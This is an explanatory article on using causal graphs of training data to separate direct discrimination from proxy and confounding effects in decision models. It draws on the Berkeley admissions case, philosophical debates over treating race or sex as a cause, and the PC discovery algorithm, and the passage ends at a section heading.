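# Separating direct discrimination from proxy effects with causal graphs of training data

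## What the method separates and the concepts it needs

Causal analysis of discrimination is a family of statistical methods that divide a gap between groups, such as a difference in loan approval rates, by what produces it. The analyst draws a diagram of the variables in a decision model's training data, with arrows from causes to effects. The analyst then uses the diagram and the data to estimate how much of the gap comes directly from race or sex, how much passes through other features that race or sex influences, and how much arises in some other way. The methods apply to both human and automated decisions, and researchers have tried them on university admissions, credit and hiring.

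Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loan decisions, and the model approves Black applicants less often than white ones. Loan officers may have refused people for being Black, and the model reproduces the pattern. The model may give weight to postcode, which in a segregated city is nearly as good as a record of race. It may give weight to income, which is lower on average among the bank's Black applicants. Or race and the decision may have a common source, such as region. If most of the Black applicants live in a region where the branches refuse more people of every race, there will be a gap even though race had no effect on anyone's application. Several of these causes can operate at once, and they call for different repairs; deleting race from the model's inputs, for example, would not remove a gap caused by stricter branches.

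*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) tries to translate the legal concepts of direct and indirect discrimination into causal language. Direct discrimination (in US law, roughly disparate treatment) is treating a person worse because of race or sex. Indirect discrimination (roughly disparate impact) is applying a neutral-looking rule that puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The statistical terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" sound similar, but they refer to quantities defined relative to a particular causal graph, and measuring one does not decide a legal case.

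### Arrows, paths and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram of variables and arrows, with no loops. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first, while holding the rest of the graph still, could change the second. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out that influence. Here A stands for the protected attribute (a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination), Y for the decision in the training data and Ŷ for the model's output. In the simplest graph, A → Y, the protected attribute itself affects the decision. Three other graphs, each with three variables, introduce most of the remaining terms.

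| Graph | Name of the middle variable | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| A → M → Y | M is a mediator | Race affects income, and income affects approval |
| A ← C → Y | C is a confounder | Region affects both who applies and how strict the branch is |
| A → Y ← U | Y is a collider | Race and unrecorded savings both affect approval |

Adjusting for a variable means comparing only people who share the same value of it. Adjusting for a confounder removes a misleading association. Adjusting for a mediator removes a real part of A's effect, which is right when the goal is to measure the rest of the effect and a mistake otherwise. Adjusting for a collider creates an association that was not there. Loan approval is a collider if loan officers demand more of Black applicants and also look at savings that never enter the database. Among the people who got loans, the Black borrowers will then have more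 savings than the white ones, even if the two groups of applicants had equal savings. An analyst who has only the approved loans might conclude that race affects how much people save.

A variable's column in a database does not show its causal role. Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2015), in *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination*, describe a credit dataset in which the women have low incomes and the bank refuses people with low incomes. The same correlations could arise in two ways. If the link between sex and income is an accident of which women ended up in the dataset, the association between sex and refusal is spurious. If the women have low pay because they are female, sex is an indirect cause of refusal, and Bonchi and colleagues would want an audit to flag it.

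An intervention distinguishes a causal effect from an association. To intervene on a variable is to set it to a value by force, written do(A = a), which erases every arrow pointing into it in the graph. Merely observing that A equals a is different, because the people who happen to have that value may differ in other ways too. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, show the difference with an invented system for firing teachers, which is suspected of penalising those whose pupils start the year with low scores. Half the schools are in rich neighbourhoods and half in poor ones, and 80% of classes in the poor neighbourhoods start low, against 20% in the rich ones. The system fires 5.8% of the teachers with low-scoring classes and 5.8% of those with high-scoring classes, so the rates look fair. But in rich neighbourhoods it fires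 a quarter of the teachers with low-scoring classes, which the overall rate conceals because there are few such teachers. If every teacher were given a low-scoring class, the system would fire 13% of them, compared with about 4.4% if every teacher were given a high-scoring one. Neighbourhood is the confounder here, and it completely hides a large effect. Confounding can also produce a gap in rates where there is no effect.

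A counterfactual concerns a particular person: given that the bank refused this applicant, what would it have done had she been white? *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; originally 2001) quotes a 1996 US appeals court, which said the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the ...". Pearl's definition of a direct effect follows that wording closely. The direct effect is the change in Y when A changes but each mediator keeps the value it would have had without the change. The indirect effect is the change in Y when A stays the same but the mediators take the values they would have had if A had changed. The rest of the gap, which is due to confounders, is the spurious effect.

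### What a gap in rates leaves open: Berkeley, 1973

An approval gap combines the effects of all these mechanisms. Collecting more applications measures the gap more precisely but does not separate the mechanisms, and Plečko and Bareinboim point out that purely statistical measures fail to separate them even with unlimited data. A feature is justified if the decision may use it although A influences it. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) proved in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* that, even when everyone agrees on which features are justified, no general test using only the joint distribution of the variables can determine whether A reaches the prediction by some other route, because different graphs can generate the same distribution.

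Nearly everyone in the field uses the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In their 1975 article *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined 12,763 applications for the fall of 1973. Berkeley admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women, 277 fewer women than if the rates had been equal. Since the departments' own faculty made most of the decisions, the three researchers looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 departments where a comparison was possible, four showed a statistically significant bias against women, but their combined shortfall of 26 women was too small to explain the overall gap. Six showed a bias against men, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

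The explanation was that men and women applied to different departments. Almost two-thirds of the applicants to English were women, against 2% in mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted women tended to be harder to get into. Bickel and colleagues calculated the expected number of women admitted department by department and found that Berkeley had admitted 60 more than expected. A pattern that disappears or reverses when the data are split this way is called Simpson's paradox.

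The six largest departments show it on a smaller scale. Together they admitted 44.5% of 2,691 men and 30.4% of 1,835 women, according to R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*. Some later papers take their 14-point gap from these figures; the gap for the whole campus is nearer ten. The breakdown below follows DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, except for the number of men in department A, where its 835 must be a misprint for 825, the number that fits the total.

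| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |

About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A or B, which admitted most of their applicants. To remove the influence of department choice, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, average each sex's admission rates across departments, weighting each department by its total number of applicants of both sexes. The weighted average is 39% for men and 43% for women.

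In the causal graph, one arrow runs from sex to department choice, another runs from department to admission, and a third may run directly from sex to admission. Comparing men and women within a department blocks the path through department and leaves the direct arrow. Pearl asks what would happen if the women kept their choice of department and only the sex on the application form changed.

This depends on several assumptions. Bickel and colleagues assumed that the men and women applying to any given discipline were equally well qualified, but conceded later in the same article that this was clearly false in its widest sense, mainly because of differences in preparation in mathematics. An average can also hide biases that cancel out. To show this, they invented two departments, "machismatics", which admits 50 women too few, and "social warfare", which admits 50 too many, so the adjusted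 total is zero.

The statistician William Kruskal raised the more damaging objection in an exchange with Bickel. Something outside the data, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Department would then be a collider, and adjusting for it would link sex to the hidden factor. For example, if only exceptionally well-prepared women applied to department A, while men applied whatever their preparation, the women there would be better candidates than the men. An unbiased committee might then have admitted 95% of the women, so the 82% in the table could reflect discrimination against them.

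Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) write in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* that later papers using the example mostly passed over Kruskal's point. Their own analysis allows for a hidden common cause of department and admission, and gives a test that can prove the presence of a direct effect but never its absence. For each department, the test calculates the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, and the same share for women, and takes the larger. It does the same for those who applied there and were rejected, then adds the two results. If the sum exceeds one for any department, sex must have affected admission directly. The sums for all six departments are well below one, and Bhadane and colleagues conclude that these data cannot settle whether the decisions were fair.

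That verdict is right, but the departments would have passed almost however the admissions committees behaved. The sum for a department can exceed one only if its share of the male applicants and its share of the female applicants add up to more than 100%. The highest total is 44%, in department C, so all six departments would have passed even if they had rejected every woman and admitted every man. The bounds on the size of the effect are just as loose. If everyone had applied to department A, being a woman instead of a man could have changed the chance of admission by anything from minus 84 to plus 80 percentage points. The familiar reading of Berkeley, that the committees were fair and the disparity came from elsewhere, therefore depends on assuming that no hidden factor of Kruskal's kind was at work. It also depends on treating department choice as an innocent explanation. Bickel and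 colleagues thought that schooling and upbringing had steered women toward crowded, poorly funded fields, so they considered the path through department free of bias by the committees, but not free of bias altogether.

### Leaving race out, and scoring the inputs

A lender may reply that race is not among its model's inputs, a policy the literature calls unawareness. Kilbertus and colleagues draw Ŷ as a variable whose only incoming arrows come from the model's inputs. In such a graph, unawareness deletes the arrow A → Ŷ but leaves the paths from race through income and through postcode, as well as any association through region.

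Pearl considered the same policy in hiring. If the law forbids employers to ask about an applicant's sex, and nothing else reveals it, then any remaining difference between men and women is the indirect effect. The second condition matters because other features can reveal a protected attribute. Postcode, first name and school all give clues to race, for example, and a model can combine dozens of weak clues. Such features may be proxies. A proxy is a feature that carries information about A and whose use in the decision is unjustified, although writers disagree about the exact definition.

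Training can make direct and proxy effects harder to separate, because it can turn a direct effect of race on Y into an indirect effect on Ŷ. Suppose officers refused Black applicants because of their race. A model trained to predict those decisions without race as an input will do better by using postcode as a proxy for race, even if postcode played no part in the officers' thinking. An auditor who looks only at the model would find no arrow from race and might miss where the pattern came from, which is one reason to draw a graph for the training data as well as the model. The auditor also needs to know the applicants' race to measure any of these effects, so the model is harder to check if the bank never records it.

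Another common response is to compute feature attributions. The best known are SHAP values, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP splits the difference between one applicant's score and the average score among the model's inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the score as each is added. A bank might learn that income accounts for most of a low score and postcode for very little.

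SHAP values help explain the model, but they describe only how it turns inputs into a score and don't account for where the inputs came from. With the same model and the same data, income gets the same SHAP value whether race affects income or region affects both. If race is not an input, it gets no SHAP value, however much of the racial gap in scores passes through postcode. Some later variants also use a causal graph, but they rely on that graph to separate direct discrimination from proxy effects, and someone still has to draw and justify it.

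### Where the method came from

Social scientists had long split effects into direct and indirect parts, but only in linear models, where each arrow has a single coefficient. In nonlinear models, the direct effect depends on the level at which the mediators are held, and no variable can be held fixed to isolate the indirect effect. James Robins and Sander Greenland got around the first problem in 1992 by defining the "pure" direct effect. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) notes that Pearl adopted their definition and renamed it the "natural" direct effect. Pearl's 2001 paper also covered indirect effects without assuming linearity, and generalised both kinds to path-specific effects, which are the parts of A's effect that travel along a chosen set of paths. His examples included sex discrimination in hiring, birth-control pills and aspirin.

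Computer scientists came to the subject separately, by searching databases of past decisions for signs of unlawful treatment, which they called discrimination discovery. Dino Pedreschi and co-authors extracted classification rules from the records and ranked them by measures taken from law. Binh Luong and co-authors compared each refused member of a protected group with the most similar people inside and outside the group. Nearly all of this work relied on correlation. Bonchi and colleagues, who review it, tried to do better by building a network in which every cause must come before its effect and make that effect more likely. The analyst supplies the order in time.

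The two lines of work merged between 2017 and 2019, in papers that most current practice builds on. Kilbertus and colleagues put justified features and proxies into the graph. Matt Kusner and co-authors proposed counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision stay the same under a hypothetical change in the protected attribute. Lu Zhang and co-authors in 2017, and Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser in 2018, used path-specific effects to measure and remove discrimination. Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim split an observed gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts in 2018, and Silvia Chiappa proposed a path-specific version of counterfactual fairness in 2019.

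Applying the method to a particular model takes several steps, each of which uses the result of the one before. The analyst first chooses which decision to examine and settles what "race" or "sex" stands for in it. The analyst then builds the graph from knowledge of the institution and, with some caution, from the data. Next, someone must judge which of the graph's paths count as discrimination, since there is little point in computing the size of each part before that. After computing the sizes, the analyst checks how far they depend on assumptions that no data can test. The last step is to decide what to change in the data, the model or the bank itself.

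## Choosing the decision to examine and what race or sex stands for

A bank that wants to know whether its lending discriminates could study the past decisions in its training data, the scores its model now produces, or the approvals and refusals that customers receive. It also has to define the race variable, A, in its graph. The race an applicant ticks on a form, the race a loan officer takes the applicant to be, and a first name that hints at race are different variables with different causes and effects. An analyst who skips these choices can still draw a graph and calculate numbers from it, but it will be unclear what the numbers measure.

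### Label, score or final decision

The label Y usually records what people decided, and people can respond to race itself, so a graph of the labels needs an arrow from A to Y unless the analyst has reason to omit it. Other labels record an event after the decision. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) gives loan default and rearrest while on bail as typical examples. An arrow from race to default would mean that race affects repayment by some route missing from the graph, for instance because employers lay off Black workers first. It would not show that the bank had discriminated. Rearrest depends on the police as well as the defendant, so an arrow from race to rearrest could reflect discrimination by the police rather than by the court that uses the prediction.

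The score Ŷ is a fixed function of the model's inputs. If race is not one of them, changing race while holding every input still cannot change the score, so the direct effect is exactly zero for every applicant. This follows from the list of inputs alone, without any loan data, but the analysis will reproduce it only if the graph includes every input. If the model uses postcode and the graph omits it, the path from race through postcode to the score has no mediator in the graph, and the analysis will count it as a direct effect. Even when the direct effect on the score is zero, the labels may still carry direct discrimination. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) report in *Mutatis Mutandis* that one interpretation of EU law ties direct discrimination to whether the protected attribute is an input to the model, although some recent writers would include models that can infer it.

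To reach a final decision, the bank compares the score with a cutoff and may send borderline cases to an underwriter. A single cutoff for everyone adds no arrow from A, but two extra points help only the people just below the cutoff, so the gap in average scores is a poor guide to the gap in approvals. Separate cutoffs by race would make race an input to the decision. Human review can also reintroduce a direct effect, since an underwriter who sees the applicant's name can overrule the score, and an audit of the model alone would miss this. If the bank later retrains the model on its final decisions, any such effect passes into the next set of labels. It makes sense to start with the final decision, because that is what affects applicants, and then examine the scores and labels to find where a gap arose.

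### Three readings of the node A

On the broadest reading, A is the race a person has lived as since birth, which databases often record by asking the person. Intervening on A would mean changing the person's whole life. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses an imaginary experiment, proposed by the philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi, that changes a child's race by altering the genes of the fetus. Weinberger argues that even if this experiment made sense, it would be the wrong one for a dispute about a job, because the person, having lived a different life, would probably never have applied.

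A can instead stand for race as the decision-maker perceives it. Intervening on A then changes the loan officer's belief about the applicant's race but not the applicant's past. Income is no longer a mediator, because the officer's belief did not cause it. The mediators are now what the belief can influence, such as the questions the officer asks and how trustworthy the applicant seems.

In the narrowest reading, A is a signal, such as a first name, an accent or a photograph. Signals are easy to change, and researchers have often tested employers by swapping the names on otherwise identical CVs. Kilbertus and colleagues separate race from proxies such as names partly because it is hard to say what an intervention on race would be, and much easier for a name.

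| Reading of A | What the intervention changes | Possible mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Race as lived since birth | A whole life | Schooling, income, postcode, credit history, treatment by bank staff |
| Race as the officer perceives it | One belief, at one moment | The officer's questions, impressions and notes |
| A signal of race | A name, accent or photograph | What the reader infers from it about race, and perhaps about class |

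Changing what the race variable stands for usually means redrawing the graph. Weinberger considers a simple model of hiring in which race affects the decision directly and also through qualifications, because earlier discrimination kept some candidates from acquiring them. If the race node were relabelled "perceived race", the arrow to qualifications would no longer make sense, since this employer's perception could not have affected what the candidate studied years ago. One remedy is to include both variables, with an arrow from lived race to perceived race and another from perceived race to the decision.

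Perceived race may have other causes. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) cites research by Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner, who found that Americans become more likely to classify a person as white when that person's status rises. If loan officers do the same, there is an arrow from income to perceived race, and income is a confounder.

Perceived race is a sensible meaning for A when modeling the officers who produced the labels or the underwriter at the end of the process, but not when modeling the score, because a scoring model has no beliefs about anyone's race. In a graph of the score, A has to be either lived race, which reaches the model through its inputs, or a signal that is itself an input. The available data may not match the chosen meaning. For example, a bank might have applicants' own answers about race, while its officers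 inferred race from names and addresses. Where the two differ, the analysis will misjudge how the officers responded to perceived race.

### Whether race is something that can change

The statistician Paul Holland objected in 1986 to treating attributes such as race as causes at all, under the slogan "no causation without manipulation". In the framework he shared with Donald Rubin, the effect of a treatment t on a unit u, such as a person, is Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u), the unit's outcome with the treatment minus its outcome without it. The same unit must therefore be able to receive the treatment or go without it. A patient can take a drug or not, but Holland argued that an attribute can change only if the unit becomes a different unit, so someone who says an attribute caused an outcome is reporting only an association.

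Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology, adds that race shapes a person long before the decision being examined. The title of her article refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy, who is Black, puts on white make-up to see how New York treats a white man. Murphy's education, humour, dress and manner developed while he was living as a Black man in the United States, so an analyst who adjusts for them removes part of the effect of race. Imagining a white Eddie Murphy aged 23 also means imagining a different life for him up to that age.

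The practical impossibility of an intervention is a weak objection to treating race as a cause. Weinberger points out that no ethics board would let researchers force people to smoke, but it is clear enough what the experiment would be. He thinks the important question is whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties. If everything else about a person had to change as well, saying that race caused a refusal would be no different from saying that it was merely evidence that a refusal was likely. Often the problem is that too many interventions are possible. Researchers might change a person's appearance, other people's beliefs about the person, or the racial inequalities of the whole society, and each change would have different effects.

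On this reading, Holland's objection is that researchers must say which intervention they mean. The difficulty is serious for lived race but only mild for a name on a form. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that using make-up and invented names avoids the practical problem, but objects that these methods rest on a mistaken idea of what race is.

### Whether race has a separate direct effect

In *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022) state a view common in this field, that an effect along the direct path can never be justified, whereas an effect through a mediator may be, depending on the mediator. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that the two kinds of effect can be separated.

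They challenge modularity, the assumption that each equation in a causal model describes a separate mechanism, which can be changed without altering the others. The Berkeley graph has two equations, M = f(A) for how sex (A) affects the choice of department (M), and Y = g(A, M) for how both affect admission (Y). Measuring the direct effect of sex means changing A in the second equation alone, which makes sense only if modularity holds.

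Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to religion. Suppose a causal graph has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. Modularity implies that all Catholics could start going to synagogue on Saturdays instead of to Mass while "Catholic" kept its meaning and all its other effects. But Mass and the papacy are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of it, much as hydrogen atoms are part of a water molecule rather than causes of it. Philosophers call this relation constitution. Unlike a cause, which comes before its effect, the parts that constitute a thing exist along with it.

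Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same of sex. In a society that steers boys toward mathematics and girls away from it, that pattern is part of what being male or female means socially, so holding department constant does not isolate sex. Likewise, if neighbourhood or occupation is part of what race is, a bank that refuses people because of their neighbourhood is acting on race, and calling the effect indirect does not settle whether the bank discriminated.

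They support this with a thought experiment about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is being irrational and unkind, but few would think this as grave as rejecting women. They argue that the difference lies in how sex shapes people's prospects in many areas of life, and a causal graph draws those same patterns as separate effects. *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), published in the online magazine Phenomenal World, makes a similar point about name-swapping experiments. Researchers compare Greg with Jamal and not Katie with Claire, and only the social history behind the names explains that choice.

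Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by reviewing theories of race. Sceptics hold that races do not exist, which leaves nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that history and unequal power created racial categories, and on that view race does not vary separately from a person's social position. Perhaps only the old biological theory, which Kasirzadeh and Smart regard as scientifically outdated, makes race a trait that one could change while keeping the rest of the person the same. They still see a use for counterfactuals in some causal work, and offer ten kinds of question for modellers to answer first, including what the modellers take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning it into a random variable.

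The answer to a legal claim sometimes depends on what the protected category includes. Weinberger describes a dispute over whether an employer who fires a man for being married to a man has discriminated by sex. Comparing him with a woman married to a man, who would have kept the job, suggests that the employer has, but comparing him with a woman married to a woman, who would also have been fired, suggests the opposite. Data on firings cannot show which comparison is right, because that depends on whether sexual orientation belongs to the social category of sex.

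The constitution objection is strongest against claims about a changed society. An analyst might ask what the approval gap would be if Black families had the incomes and neighbourhoods of white families. Race would mean something different in that society, and lenders might respond to it differently, so today's equations are a poor guide. The objection is weaker when the question concerns a single application. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an experimenter can tell a decision-maker about a Catholic who never goes to Mass and observe the decision, but deny that this isolates the effect of Catholicism. Changing the sex on one application to Berkeley would not change what mathematics means to anyone, and the committee's response would still be worth knowing.

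The objection is even weaker against calculations on a model that is already built. The scoring formula stays the same whatever inputs the analyst feeds into it, so the last equation in the graph is separable from the others. Whether the result should be called an "effect of race" remains open. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace causal graphs with constitutive diagrams, which show the social facts that make up a category, but they give no way to estimate anything from these diagrams. Álvarez and Ruggieri complain that Kohler-Hausmann offers no alternative to the causal approach, and the complaint is fair where an auditor has to produce a figure.

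### Perceptions, bundles and signals

James Greiner and Donald Rubin answered the manipulation objection in 2011 by changing the unit to the decision-maker and the treatment to the race that the decision-maker perceives. Perceived race can vary, and the perception happens at a definite time, so researchers can adjust for facts about the applicant from before that moment. According to Kohler-Hausmann, this approach assumes that decision-makers share the same concept of each race, that it doesn't matter how they came to perceive it, and that the race one decision-maker perceives doesn't affect another's decisions.

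What an analyst may adjust for can depend on the timing. In a case that ended in 2015, the US Justice Department accused a North Carolina sheriff's office of targeting Latino drivers. Its expert used 20,059 traffic-stop forms to estimate the effect of being Latino on what happened after a stop, such as a warning or an arrest. The judge objected that the drivers were not similar enough, partly because the analysis left out factors such as each driver's behaviour toward the officer. But the officer judges a driver's behaviour after seeing the driver, and this judgment may depend on the driver's race. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, this judgment is a possible mediator, and adjusting for it could hide the discrimination the expert was looking for.

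Greiner and Rubin's solution excludes any effects race had before the encounter. Even if earlier discrimination lowered an applicant's income, a bank that penalises low income shows no effect of perceived race. This approach suits a lawsuit about one officer's conduct but is too narrow for a study of racial inequality in credit. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe perceived race as the predominant interpretation of race in causal inference and say that researchers commonly equate its effect with disparate treatment. If the two are the same, such studies could determine whether discrimination claims succeed in court.

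Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", a collection of elements such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which a researcher can change. They preferred the term "signal" to "perception" because an experimenter controls only what a person is shown. In a causal graph, the single node A would become several, so there would no longer be a single effect of race. Weinberger adds that the theory does not explain which elements belong in the bundle or how they relate to race as a whole. It therefore cannot explain why a researcher swaps Greg for Jamal rather than for some other name, a choice that makes sense only if the name conveys information about race.

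Weinberger proposes keeping race and its signal as separate variables. The researcher sets the signal to the value it would have had if the person's race had been different, then observes the outcome. He compares this with testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Although the value placed on authenticity is a social convention, being authentic is still different from having a certificate.

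Weinberger also reuses Kohler-Hausmann's example of a society in which Royals wear purple capes and Non-Royals step off the pavement to let them pass. She says an anthropologist who studied only the effects of capes would miss the point. Weinberger replies that giving a Non-Royal a cape and watching the other pedestrians is still a good test of whether people treat Royals differently. Both are right, because the test can show that people treat Royals differently but can't explain why the society has Royals.

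Weinberger's method works best when there are few signals. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, some academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, each copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't rule out bias against women, because people read a smile differently on a man. A fair test would have to adjust the smiling, and then every other gesture with a gendered meaning. Weinberger concedes that a claim of discrimination has no clear causal meaning when the list of signals is open-ended. An online loan form with a dozen fields is therefore a much better subject than an interview at a branch.

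He also concedes that the choice to test only the path that does not go through qualifications rests on a moral judgement that employers may use qualifications, and that his method cannot separate race from class. Even so, he thinks that abandoning causal claims about race would cripple the law, because courts have to be able to tell rejection because of race apart from rejection out of personal dislike, which is usually lawful.

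### A comparator with a different record

Álvarez and Ruggieri accept much of Kohler-Hausmann's criticism and respond by changing the comparator, the lawyers' term for the person used for comparison. In their example, a university awards tenure on the number of publications alone. Clara, a mother, and Mike each have 12 papers and are turned down. Vincent has 18 and gets tenure. Compared with Mike, Clara has no case. But if she published six fewer papers because of motherhood, she would otherwise have matched Vincent, and compared with him she does have a case. They call Mike the *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") comparator and Vincent the *mutatis mutandis* ("with the necessary changes made") comparator. In a causal graph, the comparison with Mike measures only the direct effect of sex, while the comparison with Vincent also includes the indirect effect through publications.

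They tried both on data about 21,790 law school applicants, using an invented admission rule that weights college grades at 60% and an admission test at 40%, and accepts totals above 20.8. For each non-white applicant, they compared the rejection rates of the 50 most similar non-white and the 50 most similar white applicants. When they matched the white applicants to the non-white applicant's actual record, they found 61 possible cases of discrimination, or 1.7% of the non-white applicants. When they instead matched the white applicants to the record their causal model predicted the non-white applicant would have had if white, they found 337, or 9.6%. For women, the figures were 229 and 253.

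The rule explains most of this. It uses only grades and test results, so a white applicant with the same record always gets the same decision. The 61 cases can therefore only come from inexact matches. The larger number depends on a regression in which being non-white lowers grades by 0.22 points and the test result by 4.64. Reversing those effects raises a non-white applicant's total by about two points, enough to lift anyone with a total above roughly 18.8 over the cutoff. For women the adjustment changes the total by less than 0.2, so the choice of comparator matters little for them.

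This reply goes further than the others toward counting what race did before the decision. According to Phenomenal World, Kohler-Hausmann herself wrote that the ideal experiment would remove the average differences that racial institutions had produced. But the causal model still treats race as a switch at the top of the graph, so the constitution objection applies to it too. Phenomenal World (2019) criticises the same feature in path-specific methods. Álvarez and Ruggieri concede that their comparator expresses a view of what equality should be, and that the imagined record is only one of several plausible ones. The parties to a dispute would also have to agree on the causal model. The 4.64 points are an effect of race only if nothing else, such as the region where the applicants grew up, accounts for part of the difference.

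## Building the causal graph from knowledge and from data

After choosing which decision to study and defining A, the analyst must place every other column of the data in the graph. The analyst can draw the arrows from knowledge of the institution or use causal discovery, in which an algorithm infers some of them from the data. Many analyses combine the two. The choice matters a great deal, because research teams have divided the same income gap in the same census records into direct, indirect and spurious parts and disagreed about which part is largest.

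### Drawing the graph in four groups

To draw the graph by hand, an analyst has to decide for each pair of variables whether an arrow runs one way, the other way or not at all, and ten variables form 45 pairs. Plečko and Bareinboim reduce the work with a template called the standard fairness model, which has four groups of variables: the protected attribute A, the confounders C, the mediators M and the outcome Y. Arrows may run from A to M and Y, from C to M and Y, and from M to Y. A and C may be associated through causes outside the data, but neither affects the other.

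The analyst places each variable by asking whether A could have affected it. If A is race as lived since birth, then schooling, income and credit history go into M. Year of birth goes into C. Race does not affect it, but the groups may differ in age, and age affects income.

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the analyst can leave the arrows inside each group unspecified. The analyst doesn't have to decide, for example, whether income determines where people live or the reverse. The template also always allows an arrow from A to Y, so the size of the direct effect still has to be estimated, whereas an algorithm that deletes this arrow sets the effect to zero.

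Because the template puts all the mediators in one group, the analyst gets a single indirect effect and can't tell how much of it passes through income and how much through postcode. Berarducci and colleagues use formulas that split this effect by mediator, but the analyst must then put the mediators in causal order, and different orders can give different answers. They prove that the order makes no difference if the model is linear and the mediators are independent of one another given A and C, which is hardly true of income and postcode. The template also assumes that no unrecorded variable affects two of the groups, except possibly A and C.

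Some variables are hard to classify as mediators or confounders. Current postcode is usually a mediator, since discrimination by landlords and lenders affects where people live. The neighbourhood where someone grew up is closer to a confounder, because their parents chose it and it affects schooling and income in its own right. A bank usually has only the current postcode, which for many applicants reflects both discrimination and where they grew up. The classification also depends on how A is defined. If A is race as the loan officer perceives it, neither postcode nor income is a mediator.

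Age can also be difficult to place, even though neither race nor sex changes anyone's date of birth. The men and women in a dataset may differ in age, for example if it covers only people in work and women tend to stop working earlier. That link comes from selection, not from an effect of sex on age. Age therefore fits imperfectly in C, but the other places for it are worse.

Marital status is even harder to place in the graph. Sex may affect when people marry and whether they remarry, which would make marital status a mediator. Or the men and women in the data may differ in marital status only because of how the data were collected. Marriage and income also affect each other over the years, which a graph without loops can't show if each has only one node.

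Moving a variable from the mediators (M) to the confounders (C) usually changes the direct effect little, because in both cases the analyst compares men and women who share the same value of that variable. But any effect that passed through it now counts as spurious rather than indirect. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a three-variable graph, in which reversing the arrow between the protected attribute and the third variable reduces the indirect effect to zero.

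### Learning the graph with the PC algorithm

The best-known discovery algorithm is PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with a line between every pair of variables, deletes lines by testing for independence, and works out the direction of as many of the remaining lines as it can.

Suppose a bank records each applicant's race, age, income and loan decision. Race and age both affect income, and race and income both affect the loan decision. Race and age are unrelated among the applicants. The analyst doesn't know these relationships and gives the four columns to PC, which begins with six lines, one between each pair of columns.

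The PC algorithm first tests each pair of variables without holding anything else fixed. Race and age are independent, so it deletes the line between them. Age and approval are associated because older applicants earn more. Comparing only applicants with the same income does not remove this association, because income is a collider between race and age. Among people with equal incomes, age is associated with race, and race affects approval. The association disappears only among applicants who share both income and race. PC then deletes the line between age and approval, leaving four lines: race–income, age–income, income–approval and race–approval.

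Next, PC looks for colliders. Race and age each have a line to income but none to each other, and they were independent before the algorithm held income fixed. They would have been dependent if income were a mediator between them or a common cause of both, so both arrows must point into income.

These arrows determine the others. If approval affected income, income would be a collider between age and approval, and holding it fixed would not have helped separate them, so the arrow must run from income to approval. Race affects income, which affects approval, so an arrow from approval to race would complete a loop. The last arrow therefore runs from race to approval, and PC has correctly found the direct effect.

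This worked only because the bank recorded age. Without that column, race, income and approval are all associated with one another, and no test gives a reason to delete a line. The three arrows can be drawn in six ways without forming a loop, and all six fit the data equally well, including one in which approval causes both income and race.

Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. They have the same lines and the same colliders among those whose two causes have no line between them. PC therefore returns a partly directed graph, in which a line has no arrowhead if its direction differs between equivalent graphs. More data does not reveal the direction of such a line. Binkytė and colleagues generated 100,000 records from a known graph with six variables and seven arrows. PC and two other algorithms each oriented four of the arrows correctly and left the other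 three as plain lines.

### What the algorithm takes for granted

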